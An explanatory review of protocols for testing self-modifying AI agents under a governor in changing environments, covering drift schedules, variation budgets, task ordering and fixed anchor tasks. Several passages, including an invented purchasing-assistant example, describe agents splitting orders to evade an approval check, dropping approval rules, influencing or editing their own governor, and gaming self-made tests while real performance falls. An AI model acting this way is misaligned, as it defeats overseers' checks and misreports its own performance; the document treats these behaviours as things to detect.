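# Reproducible simulation protocols for evaluating self-governing learning agents in changing environments

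## What is a self-governing learning agent, and why do ordinary benchmarks fail to test it?

A self-governing learning agent is an AI agent that keeps changing itself from experience after deployment, while part of the same system decides which of those changes and which of its actions to allow. An agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, calling programs, sending messages or placing orders, and observing the results. Most recent examples are built around a large language model. Developers want these agents to learn because their environments change, and because an agent that retains nothing from earlier jobs repeats its mistakes. Agents are usually tested on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Most benchmarks are designed on the assumption that the agent stays the same throughout the test.

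The procedure that turns experience into a change in the agent is its update rule. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of programming agents, give a compact formula for it. Let Aₜ be the agent after t rounds of change, τₜ the record of what it did on a task, and fₜ the feedback that it received. In slightly simplified notation, the update rule U proposes a candidate

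Cₜ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ),

and the next agent Aₜ₊₁ is Cₜ if the candidate passes review and the old Aₜ if it does not. The governor is the part that makes this decision. It may also reverse a change later, or stop an action before it takes effect. Only changes that outlast the task count as changes to the agent. An agent that corrects a faulty order has altered the order; if it also writes itself a note about the fault and reads the note next time, it has altered itself.

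The environment is non-stationary, meaning its rules change over time. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most general case with six elements, each of which may depend on time: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the rewards, the transitions (how an action leads from one state to the next), the possible observations, and how those observations depend on the state. Practical benchmarks usually divide time into segments and vary only a few of these elements, often the rewards and the transitions.

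### A term that no field owns

"Self-governing learning agent" is not a settled term. The relevant work is spread over three literatures that overlap less than one might expect.

Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and reward across a stream of tasks without starting over. Pan and colleagues present its central problem as a balance between keeping old skills (stability), acquiring new ones (plasticity) and staying within limits on memory and computation. This framing has no standard place for a governor or for an agent that rewrites its own way of learning. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) observes that classical learning theory typically assumes a learning mechanism fixed in advance, and that self-modification removes this assumption.

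The self-modification part of the definition comes from work on self-evolving language-model agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines such an agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or structure based on its own experience, with the aim of doing better later. It adds that researchers have not yet settled the boundaries of the field. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the changes to actually improve later work. That requirement is awkward for a tester, because the test is supposed to find out whether the agent improves, and an agent that gets worse needs testing at least as much.

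The governor comes from the third literature, runtime governance. In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) propose an architecture in which a deterministic program, separate from the language model, checks the agent's workflow against written rules. But controls of this general kind were developed for systems that don't change. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that identity labels, permissions and guardrails all become less effective when an agent keeps rewriting itself. They propose letting a robot's competence grow freely while expanding its authority only with the operator's signature. This is a position paper, and its main working example is the group's own system, as they disclose. Still, it connects the two halves of the problem more directly than most of the literature does.

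### Changing the weights or changing the harness

A language-model agent can store what it learns in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, or in the harness. The harness is everything around the model that shapes what it does, including instructions, memory, skills (stored procedures for reuse), tools and control code. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional office work, describes both kinds of learning with one update rule that takes the weights, the harness state and new experience, and returns new weights, a new harness state, or both. When the weights are frozen, all learning happens in the harness.

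Where an agent adapts affects its behavior as well as its scores. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave one nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks from four environments, in five different orders per environment. With no carry-over between tasks, the model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. Replaying earlier attempts in its input raised this to 49.4 percent, and reinforcement learning on a small set of added weights brought it to 51.6 percent. But the agents that relied on replay often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, and the weight training helped to restore those habits. Success rates alone would not have revealed this difference in behavior. The ranking comes from one small model and may not hold for larger ones.

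Harness changes are also easier to read and undo than weight changes. An operator can often find a bad note and delete it, whereas going back to an earlier set of weights discards everything learned since. Zhou and colleagues catalogued fourteen coding products that retain what they learn and found none that publicly documents lasting weight updates from a user's own project. An agent can still change while its model stays frozen. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states formally that each adopted edit changes the agent that will write the next edit.

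### Who controls the governor

A governor can do more than approve or reject actions. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns physical machines, it also admits new capabilities, checks actions against policy, monitors execution, interrupts, rolls back, calls in a human and keeps logs. Whether these functions bind the agent depends on how the parts are connected. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates voluntary compliance, where the agent itself calls the checking program and can skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the check. The paper counts only enforced compliance as governance.

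An agent may be able to influence even an enforced check. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), it has little room to do so, because every proposed update must pass a series of gates, one of which rejects anything that would override a frozen set of policies. In *Argus* (2026), a runtime for long tasks, experience can update even the verification rules, once an authorized role commits the change. Intermediate cases are easy to miss. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a language model reviews edits to a skill by comparing the old and new text on two criteria, and accepts an edit if both scores reach 0.5. The agent system cannot edit this reviewer but may still influence it, because the system writes the text that the reviewer reads.

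Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, treat the layer that accepts or rejects self-edits as part of the learner's own state, and warn that an agent able to modify this layer can keep its short-term performance while correction becomes less effective. Their argument is mostly theoretical, with a small synthetic study. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a related weakness. They report experiments in which agents' self-assigned verification scores stayed near perfect while sealed tests of deployment performance showed low or falling results. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) likewise argues that agents can game tests they create themselves, and that an evolving memory needs an external gate based on verified outcomes. A test must therefore specify whether the agent can edit its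 governor, influence the verdicts through what it writes, or do neither.

### An invented example: the purchasing assistant

In an invented example, a company tests a purchasing assistant in simulation before letting it spend money. The assistant handles domestic orders (A), imports (B) and returns (C). Its language model stays frozen, but it may rewrite its own notes and procedures, so it learns only through changes to its harness. It has two standing rules: get approval for any order above $1,000, and never show one supplier's quote to another. A governor reviews each self-edit the assistant proposes and each order before it is sent. The experimenter chooses whether the assistant can influence this governor.

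Suppose an import fails because the customs form lacks a product code. The assistant sees the rejection and drafts a new step for its import procedure, the governor accepts the draft, and the next import uses it. Zhou and colleagues call these four stages observation, proposal, adoption and reuse, and the agent changes only at adoption. The company needs to know when each stage happened, because a long gap between a failure and its remedy may come from a slow learner or a slow governor.

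A harmful edit can look just as sensible. After a run of routine approvals, the hypothetical assistant might record that repeat orders from a familiar supplier need no approval. It might also learn to split a $1,600 purchase into two $800 orders, each of which passes a check applied to single orders. The rule about quotes is even harder to enforce, because whether a price in a message breaks the rule depends on where the assistant read it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that rules like this, which depend on earlier steps, can be enforced only while the agent is running.

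### What a reset hides

To observe any of this, the experimenter has the assistant work through a task stream, an ordered sequence of tasks that it learns from without being reset in between. A run is one agent's complete pass through one stream. At fixed points in the stream, the experimenter saves the agent's state as a checkpoint and tests a copy that cannot learn from the test. The purchasing assistant's checkpoint is mainly a set of text files. For an agent that trains its weights, the checkpoint must include those weights and any other state the training procedure carries forward.

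Mirtaheri and colleagues describe the more common arrangement, in which a benchmark scores every task on its own with a fresh agent. This keeps tasks independent, makes their order irrelevant, and lets another laboratory rerun any one of them. But the reset also erases what the agent has learned, which is what the evaluation needs to study. The invented assistant would lose its customs note before the next import, so the benchmark could not detect learning. It could not detect forgetting either, because the assistant would keep nothing between tasks. The note about familiar suppliers would also disappear before it could affect a second order, so an assistant whose conduct would decay over months could pass every test. *SKILL.nb* (2026) warns that when lessons enter memory without strict checks, a single wrong update can silently corrupt later behavior.

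A persistent simulated world does not fix this by itself. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that some benchmarks already keep files and applications in place during long workflows, which makes the work continuous but does not show that the agent becomes more capable.

Results from actual streams suggest that the omission matters. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five self-evolution methods on three language models over six benchmarks. It compared keeping a separate memory for each benchmark with carrying one memory across all of them, and tried the shared memory both with the benchmarks in a fixed order and with all the tasks shuffled together. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8 percent without learning. With a method that rewrites the agent's context, it averaged 47.1 percent using separate memories but only 42.4 percent in the shuffled stream. With a method based on linked memory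 notes, its average rose from 47.7 to 50.4 percent. This second result is weaker than it looks because all of the gain comes from one benchmark of telecom conversations. The score there rose from 50 to 76 percent, but the reported spread across three random task orders was 36 points in one setting and 22 in the other. The study does support the conclusions that learning can lower the score and that a result from one kind of stream is a poor guide to results in another.

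Benchmarks that carry over state are no longer rare. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists half a dozen, spanning software engineering, forecasting, database queries and games. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) runs the same tasks in sequence and independently, and reports the difference. These benchmarks mostly measure skill, and there are far fewer for conduct. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment in which norms conflict, and described the existing suites as small and not yet widely adopted.

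### Three things change, and one score moves

Removing the reset makes it harder to tell why an agent's performance changed. By the time of a late test, the agent has new notes, the environment has new prices or forms, and the governor may have new rules. If the invented assistant completes more imports in the last week than in the first, it may have learned something, but customs may also have simplified the form, or the governor may have stopped rejecting useful edits. Early and late versions of the agent, environment and governor can be combined in eight ways, and a before-and-after comparison covers only two of them.

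The three also do not change independently. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) deals with the case where deploying an edit changes the distribution of situations in which the system judges that edit. For example, an assistant that learns to favor cheap suppliers may receive more faulty goods and handle more returns, so its mix of work may differ from the one on which the governor approved the edit. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* assumes in its main setting that users' tasks do not depend on the agent. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but a purchasing assistant could easily violate it.

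Changes in the test procedure can also make the cause of a gain unclear. *Continual Learning Exam* reports a median gain of 5.3 percentage points when agents receive feedback after a failure and may submit again. This gain combines any learning from the feedback with the advantage of a second try.

A fair test of a self-governing learning agent has six requirements:

- The experimenter specifies in advance what changes in the environment, when, by how much, and whether the agent receives notice.
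- A set of reference tasks stays fixed, and every checkpoint attempts it, so that early and late scores are comparable.
- Skill and conduct get separate measures, because an assistant can complete more orders while breaking more rules.
- Each learning agent has a matched comparison, such as a copy that goes through the same stream with learning switched off.
- The experiment includes enough runs, with different random seeds and task orders, to tell an effect from luck.
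- The records preserve the starting agent, the task order, the version of the scorer and every accepted or rejected edit, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, so that another group can repeat the path as well as the final score.

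## How should the simulated environment change?

A drift schedule specifies in writing what changes in the environment, when, by how much, and whether the agent is told. Without one, two laboratories can both report that their agents coped with a changing environment after testing very different changes. For example, an assistant that adjusts easily as delivery times rise gradually over a month may fail when customs replaces a form overnight.

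Few standards exist for schedules of this kind. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *NS-Gym* that researchers who study unchanging environments share a set of standard test problems, while those who study changing ones had each built or altered their own. Their software toolkit adds controlled change to familiar simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart or crossing a slippery frozen lake. They reduce the design choices to four questions: what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it knows the new value. Anyone designing a test of a self-governing agent must also decide whether the agent's own actions alter the environment and in what order the tasks arrive.

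### What changes

The toolkit mostly alters physical quantities, such as gravity or the mass of the pole. An office agent's environment has more parts that can change. The table gives one possible change of each kind for the invented purchasing assistant.

| What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Dynamics (how the world responds to an action) | Customs starts to reject import forms without a product code |
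| Goals | The company starts to prefer fast delivery to the lowest price |
| Observations | The supplier catalogue, which used to include tax, lists prices without it |
| Rules | The limit for orders without approval falls from $1,000 to $500 |
| Permissions | The assistant loses access to one supplier's ordering system |
| Resources | The assistant may call its language model half as often per order |

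Changing one row at a time makes the result much easier to interpret. Rules also need different treatment from permissions. When a permission lapses, the simulator blocks the action and the assistant finds out at once. But when a rule changes, the forbidden action may still succeed, so an assistant without notice may have no way of learning that it did wrong. Counting its violations would then measure missing information rather than conduct. A rule change therefore needs an announcement or a policy page that the assistant can consult. Any change to the governor's own rules during the run needs a separate entry in the schedule.

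Permissions are understudied. Losing a permission shrinks the set of available actions, and Pan and colleagues report that most research on changing sets of actions or states scores agents only on new tasks. This research therefore provides little evidence about what happens to older skills.

### The shape of a change

Changes in the mix of work have a simple formal description. Suppose there are K families of tasks. At position t in the stream, the simulator picks family k with probability wₖ(t) and draws a task from it. The weights are never negative, and at every position they sum to 1:

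w₁(t) + w₂(t) + … + w_K(t) = 1.

With two families, A and B, the weight of A is always 1 − w_B(t), so a single function describes the whole schedule:

- An abrupt switch at task s: w_B(t) = 0 for t < s, and 1 for t ≥ s.
- A linear blend from task a to task b: w_B(t) = (t − a)/(b − a) between those points, 0 before them and 1 after.
- A recurring cycle with period P: w_B(t) = ½[1 − cos(2πt/P)], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 every P tasks.

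A random schedule has the same form, except that a random process determines when the weights jump. Even when the weights of a blend are set in advance, the simulator draws the tasks at random. Over 100 tasks in which w_B climbs steadily from 0 to 1, it draws about 50 tasks from B, with a standard deviation of about 4. Two laboratories that use the same formula will therefore often differ by several in how many B tasks they draw, and the order of tasks will differ too. Repeating the experiment exactly requires the list of tasks drawn as well as the weights.

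A gradual change can be a blend or an incremental change, and the two call for different behavior. In a blend, each task belongs wholly to the old family or the new one, and only the proportions change. For example, some customs offices might accept the old form while others require the new one, so the assistant must keep both procedures and tell the cases apart. In an incremental change, every task differs slightly from the one before, as when shipping costs rise by one percent a week. The agent should then keep updating a single estimate and discard the old value. Mixture weights describe a blend well, but an incremental change needs a parameter that varies within the family.

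### How much change

A variation budget puts a number on the total change that a schedule allows over a run. The idea comes from the mathematics of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options whose average rewards it does not know. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let those averages move at any time but bound the sum of the movements. If μₖ(t) is the average reward of option k at time t, then

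Σₜ maxₖ |μₖ(t+1) − μₖ(t)| ≤ V_T,

where V_T is the budget for a run of T choices. They illustrate it with two patterns that both spend a budget of 3, one spreading the change over the whole run and the other using it up in the first third. This flexibility is useful when comparing schedules. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives as the budget's main advantage that it covers slow and abrupt change alike.

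The budget also affects how well any learner can do. Performance is usually measured by dynamic regret, the reward a learner misses compared with always picking the option that is best at that moment. Besbes and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can keep this regret below the order of (K·V_T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). In an unchanging environment, known methods achieve regret of order √T. If the budget grows in proportion to the length of the run, the average regret per choice never disappears. An agent may therefore score lower only because it faced a schedule with a larger budget.

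Later work extended the measure to environments in which actions have lasting consequences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the budget as the sum of distances between each environment and the next, and leaves the choice of distance open. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) keeps one budget for rewards and another for transitions. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, combine the two as

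B_T = Σₜ (Δₜʳ + γ·V_max·Δₜᴾ).

Here Δₜʳ is the largest change in any reward at step t, Δₜᴾ is the largest change in the probabilities of what follows an action, γ discounts future rewards, and V_max is an upper bound on future reward. The factors γ and V_max convert the change in probabilities into units of reward, so that it can be added to the change in rewards.

The same sum can be applied to mixture weights. Let

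V = Σₜ ½ Σₖ |wₖ(t) − wₖ(t−1)|.

V is 1 for an abrupt switch from A to B and for a linear blend of any length. A recurring cycle adds 2 to V each period because the mix of work goes from A to B and back. The mix changes by the same total amount under any two schedules with the same V.

This version of the budget does not measure difficulty. Every complete switch counts as 1, whether the new family needs one extra field on a form or an entirely new procedure. It therefore helps to measure also how far the change sets back an agent that trained before it. *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Haj Yahmed, Bouchoucha and colleagues, 2023) counts a change as environmental drift only if it is severe enough to stop the trained agent from achieving its task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley.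 When engine force was raised from 0.0010 to 0.0012 and gravity from 0.0025 to 0.0040, the agent could no longer meet the target, and it needed 236 more episodes of ordinary continual learning to recover. Keplinger and colleagues provide a similar measure in their toolkit, which averages the change in reward across several agents that performed stably before the change. Averaging matters because a single agent may happen to be weak at exactly what changed.

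The size of a change can reverse a comparison between agents, so testing only one size can be misleading. In the frozen-lake simulation, Keplinger and colleagues changed the probability that the agent moves in its intended direction, without telling the agent. At a probability of 0.8, a conventionally trained network earned an average reward of 0.91 and an adaptive planning method earned 0.49. At 0.4, the network earned 0.22 and the planner 0.67.

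### Schedulers, update functions and random timing

In NS-Gym, a scheduler determines when a change occurs and an update function determines what it does. At every step the scheduler returns true or false, and on true the update function computes the new value of the parameter. In the toolkit's worked example, one scheduler fires at every step and adds 0.1 to the mass of the pole, while another fires every third step and moves gravity by a random amount. Writing θₜ for the changing parameters, Keplinger and colleagues summarize the mechanism as

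θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t).

Specifying a change separately from its timing lets an experimenter vary one and hold the other fixed. The same change to the import form could occur once, every fifty tasks or at random, and any difference in the results would come from the timing.

Random timing prevents an agent or its developer from tuning to known change points, but it also makes the amount of change vary between runs. In *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) tested a method that lets an agent's old value estimates fade in situations it no longer visits. One of their simulations is a lunar lander with two landing pads, where the correct pad switches with probability 0.000008 at each step. This gives 8 expected switches over a million steps, but by a Poisson approximation, about one run in five would have four or fewer, or twelve or more. The study used ten runs per environment,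 so about two such runs would be normal. Störck and colleagues released result files that record the exact step of each switch, so other researchers can check whether a poor run had unusually many switches. For another task, in which the agent must pick up the right one of two boxes, they fixed the switches at 500,000, 1,000,000 and 1,500,000 steps.

Published settings can also contain less change than their description suggests. In the same study's cart-and-pole simulation, the pushing force starts at 10.0 and has a 0.00009 probability of dropping by 0.225 at each step, down to a floor of 0.9. The force therefore reaches its floor after about 41 reductions, or roughly 450,000 steps on average. The run lasts a million steps, so the environment is stable for more than half of a typical run, and an average over the whole run mixes adaptation to change with performance in a stable environment.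 Plotting the force over time beside the scores shows when the drift stopped.

Wang and colleagues took a more controlled approach to studying how much random exploration an agent needs when its environment drifts. They ran each of 12 tasks under five patterns: steady, abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed. Drift segments occupied 20 percent of training, and the periodic pattern completed one cycle in each segment. In the simplest tasks, the goal moved by a distance of 0.5. In one set of robot simulations, an abrupt change multiplied body mass by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint friction by 0.5 to 1.5. In another set, gravity varied by up to 20 percent up or down. The changes came at the same fraction of total interaction steps for every method, and no method reset its networks or stored experience when a change occurred.

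The steady pattern gives each method its own baseline for measuring how much drift lowers its score. The shape of the drift also seems to affect which method looks better. On the simplest tasks, scores were scaled so that soft actor-critic (a common reinforcement learning algorithm) gets 1.00 in the steady environment. Under abrupt change, it scored 0.72 and proximal policy optimization, another such algorithm, scored 0.75. Under periodic change, soft actor-critic scored higher, at 0.81 to 0.71. These are averages over five random seeds with no reported spread, and the 0.03 gap under abrupt change could easily be noise.

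The patterns in that study differ in how far the goal moves as well as in shape. The linear pattern moves the goal by 0.5 in a segment. The periodic pattern moves it by the same 0.5 and back again along each axis, so the goal travels at least twice as far. Part of any difference in results between the two patterns may therefore come from the amount of movement. Wang and colleagues also chose magnitudes large enough to produce a visible burden but small enough to keep the tasks learnable. This is reasonable for comparing exploration methods, but it doesn't show how the same methods handle changes too small to notice at first.

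A schedule also needs a unit for timing changes. Wang and colleagues count interaction steps rather than elapsed time, so that a slow algorithm does not meet a change earlier in its training than a fast one. For language-model agents, counting tasks works better than counting steps, because one agent may take five actions to handle an order and another fifty. A change at the thousandth action would then reach them at quite different points in their work.

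### Silent changes

A change is silent when the agent is not told about it and must discover it by acting. NS-Gym can give the agent different levels of notice: a flag that something has changed, the flag together with the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of the environment for planning. In pole balancing with a steadily changing mass, a planner that simulates many possible futures earned 703 with notice and 149 without it. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notice generally helps, but in their results for the same simulation, AlphaZero, which combines planning with a trained network, earned less with notice (204) than without it (251).

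How hard an unannounced change is to discover depends on the feedback the agent receives. Störck and colleagues did not announce the switches in either the lander task or the box task. In the box task, the scene looks the same before and after the switch, so the agent finds out only by picking up a box and being penalized. The lander receives small rewards for approaching the correct pad, so it can notice a switch fairly quickly. Likewise, a change is harder to discover when a customs office replies "rejected" than when it replies "product code missing." The schedule should quote the reply word for word, since a small edit to an error message could produce what looks like a large improvement in learning.

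Some silent changes produce no evidence unless the agent looks for them. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) analyzes options that may improve while the learner is not choosing them, and finds that checking on them still sacrifices some reward even when the rewards have little noise. If the purchasing assistant dropped a supplier after two late deliveries, it would not learn that the supplier had since become reliable. To measure how quickly an agent adapts, an experimenter should therefore record both when the change took effect and when the agent first encountered evidence of it.

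### Changes that the agent causes

The formula θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t) does not include the agent's actions, so the environment changes on the same schedule for every agent. Many real changes depend on the agent's own actions. A supplier may withdraw credit after late payments, or run out of stock because the assistant keeps ordering from it. Störck and colleagues motivate their work with industrial transport systems whose carts wear out at rates that depend on use. In their simulations, however, drift comes either at preset steps or with a fixed probability per step, regardless of what the agent does. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the effect of use.

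Including the agent's influence requires a longer formula:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ, eₜ, uₜ),

where aₜ is what the agent did, eₜ is any outside event, and uₜ stands for the random numbers the simulator used. Two agents that act differently will now produce different values of θ, and from then on they work in different environments. Replaying one agent's recorded environment to the other would not solve this, because the second agent would receive deliveries it had not ordered and lose credit for payments it had made on time. The recording would match, but the world would no longer respond to what the agent did.

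An experimenter can still hold the remaining terms equal by starting both agents from the same state, using the same function f, and presenting the same outside events at the same task numbers. Both agents can also share random numbers, a standard simulation technique to reduce the effect of chance on a comparison. To keep these numbers matched, the simulator should derive each one from a label, such as the run, the task, the supplier and the purpose of the draw. A shared random seed is not enough, because if one agent asks a supplier for an extra quote and the simulator draws a number to answer it, every later draw in that run shifts by one place. With labels, whether supplier 4 delivers late on task 88 depends on the same number for both agents, even if only one of them orders from that supplier.

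When an agent's actions change the environment, the resulting state of the environment is part of the result. An assistant that has lost its best suppliers by the last week may handle each remaining order well and still have served the company badly. A score for the final tasks would not distinguish it from an assistant with good suppliers and poor procedures, so the records need to show the state of the environment beside the score. In open-ended worlds, where an agent's progress determines which tasks it gets next, the task list will also differ between agents.

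### The order of tasks, and a schedule for the purchasing assistant

Task order can make an agent appear to learn when it doesn't. Suppose an agent that learns nothing completes 60 percent of domestic orders, 70 percent of imports and 80 percent of returns because the tasks differ in difficulty. Its success rate will rise if the tasks arrive in that order and fall if they arrive in reverse. Pan and colleagues describe designing task sequences as the main challenge in building benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, and list difficulty and order among the factors to consider. They also report that the sequence is typically fixed, which confounds difficulty with position.

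Counterbalancing separates them by giving different runs different orders. Let y be the score on family f in position p of the stream, and suppose that

y = μ + d_f + g_p + noise,

where μ is the overall average, d_f is how easy the family is, and g_p is the effect of arriving first, second or third. With a single order, each family occurs in only one position, so no amount of data can tell d from g. If every family appears equally often in every position, the d terms contribute equally to each position's average and cancel when the averages are compared. The agent above would average 70 percent in all three positions, which correctly shows no learning.

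The invented company's basic schedule has 150 tasks: 50 domestic orders (A), then 50 imports (B), then 50 returns (C). At task 76, halfway through the imports, customs starts rejecting forms without a product code. The assistant is not told about the change, and a failed form returns only the word "rejected." The design also includes two alternative task sequences.

| Order | Tasks 1–50 | Tasks 51–100 | Tasks 101–150 | Silent change |
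|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Domestic orders | Imports | Returns | Task 76 |
| B, C, A | Imports | Returns | Domestic orders | Task 26 |
| C, A, B | Returns | Domestic orders | Imports | Task 126 |

In every order, the form changes at the 26th import. If the company had kept the change at task 76 in the second order, it would have come during the returns, after the last import, and the assistant would never have met the new form. If imports under the old and new forms count as separate families, each order contains three complete switches and has a variation budget of 3. The assistant has completed 25, 75 or 125 tasks when the form changes, depending on the order, so comparing the three orders also gives some indication of whether a longer history helps or hinders adaptation.

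The imports before and after the change should be equally hard, or a fall in the score might come from harder shipments rather than from the form. The company can split the 50 imports into two sets of 25 and swap their order in half of the runs. It also chooses all 150 tasks in advance and restores suppliers' stock and credit to fixed values before each task, but leaves the assistant's own notes untouched. The assistant's actions then cannot change the conditions of later tasks, so every version of it faces the same work. However, the test cannot detect damage that builds up in the company's relations with its suppliers. The company would need a second simulation without the resets to measure that.

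The three sequences do not balance which family comes immediately before which. Imports directly follow domestic orders in two of them, but domestic orders never directly follow imports. If notes about imports interfere with domestic orders immediately afterwards, this design could miss it. The additive formula would also be wrong, because the effect would depend on which family came before. Adding the three reversed sequences (C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C) gives every family each possible immediate predecessor equally often, but doubles the number of runs.

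## Which tasks should stay fixed while the environment changes?

Some test tasks must stay the same while the environment changes, because otherwise a score could rise either because the agent improved or because the work got easier. The experimenter keeps these anchor tasks out of the task stream and gives them to a read-only copy of the agent at several checkpoints. Skill anchors test an ability, such as filing an import form, and conduct anchors test whether the agent keeps a rule, such as getting approval for a large order.

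Agent researchers have no standard name for these tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls them hidden probes, or retention episodes when they test whether an agent has kept an earlier ability. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) uses "probe" slightly differently, to mean one of 30 unseen tasks at the end of a stream of 144 turns. Comparing learning and frozen agents on those 30 tasks can show a difference that is not visible in the score over all 144 turns. But the agent attempts them only at the end, so the results do not show when an ability appeared or whether it later declined.

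### Anchor items in educational testing

The term "anchor" comes from educational testing, which has long faced the same problem. A college admissions test uses new questions on each date, so a higher average may mean better students or easier questions. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives an example in which two versions of a test share 20 questions. One group averages 72 out of 100 on the first version and answers 65 percent of the shared questions correctly. Another group averages 77 on the second version and answers 75 percent of the shared questions correctly. The second group is 10 points better on the shared questions but only 5 points better overall, which suggests that its version was harder. Kolen warns that this greatly simplifies the real calculation, but the same logic applies to agents. The early and late agent correspond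 to the two groups, and the early and late parts of the stream correspond to the two versions. If an agent's success in the stream rises by 5 points while its anchor score rises by 10, the stream has probably become harder.

*Educational Measurement* (2026), the fifth edition of a standard handbook, lists the method among the current designs for linking tests. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, point out that an error in the conversion between versions can affect the scores of everyone who takes the test. A poor set of anchors can likewise distort every comparison between checkpoints.

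Kolen recommends that the shared questions form a "mini version" of the whole test. Suppose one group scores 70 percent on one type of question and 80 percent on another, while a second group does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both types, each group averages 75 percent. But if three-quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, the groups score 72.5 and 77.5 percent on them, and the second group wrongly appears stronger. An anchor set of mostly import tasks would similarly favor a purchasing assistant that had improved at imports and become worse at returns. Reporting a score for each task family as well as the total makes this distortion easy to spot.

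The questions can stay the same while the test around them changes. In 1986, the main national assessment of American schoolchildren showed a large, unexplained fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) investigated the fall in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that most of it probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." For an agent, the context includes the instructions, tool descriptions, time limit and scoring program.

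### Testing a copy

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a clean procedure for testing agents that learn through their harness. The experimenters set aside the held-out tasks before building the stream, then give the agent those same tasks at the start, at successive checkpoints and at the end. Every task begins from its own initial state, and the agent's memory, skills and harness stay fixed during each test. The agent does not reflect on the results, and nothing from the test enters later updates.

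An agent that trains its weights needs the same protection. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a programming agent whose training program retires each task once the agent appears to have mastered it. To check whether the agent later forgets these tasks, the experimenters test it on 300 retired tasks from each of three collections, at training steps 350 and 500, with four attempts per task. No training runs during the test, so the weights cannot change. The experimenters also copy the grading rules and other settings from training. The standard test template would have added three stopping conditions that training did not use, and the resulting failures would have looked like forgetting.

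Testing twice also deals with a selection problem. Tasks were retired because they had perfect scores, but some of those scores may have been lucky. A low score at step 350 would suggest luck, and a further fall by step 500 would suggest forgetting. The first retest is therefore the right baseline for measuring forgetting, rather than the perfect score that led to retirement.

Copying the agent's notes may not capture everything it has learned. *EvoLink-Bench* points out that an agent can reuse ordinary task files or leftover context even when its official learning state has not changed. The experimenter should therefore copy the whole workspace and run the copy in a separate simulated world, so that its test orders do not use up the original agent's stock or credit.

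Crashes also need to be recorded separately, because they can look like a severe loss of ability. In *SEAGym* (2026), one saved version of an agent solved only 6 of 80 tasks that it had seen before, but 66 attempts had ended in errors, mainly because the agent's software sent messages in an invalid order. The failures included tasks that both earlier and later versions of the agent solved.

With these precautions, fixed tasks can provide strong evidence of change. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tests skills that agents rewrote for 30 rounds without feedback. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 39.9 percent of a fixed set of tasks with the original skills and 26.7 percent with the final ones, and it did worse with the final skills in all 16 complete evaluations. GPT-6.1-Sol's pass rate fell from 52.9 to 40.2 percent, with declines in all four evaluations. Each model had the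 same tasks before and after, so the rewritten skills are the likely cause of the decline.

The invented purchasing company sets aside 30 skill anchors (ten each for domestic orders, imports and returns) and ten conduct anchors. It tests the assistant before task 1 and after every 25 tasks, which gives seven checkpoints. In all three task orderings, one checkpoint falls immediately before the customs form changes and another comes 25 tasks later. Attempting each anchor once at every checkpoint takes 280 attempts, nearly twice the 150 tasks in the stream.

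### How anchors spoil

Anchors lose their value if the agent stores them. Kolen describes a student who takes the same test twice and may score higher the second time only because the questions are familiar. A read-only copy prevents the agent from remembering the test directly, but the anchors can still leak. For example, the agent may have a search tool that covers old session logs, including those from the checkpoints. A developer may also read the failed anchors and adjust the agent to pass them.

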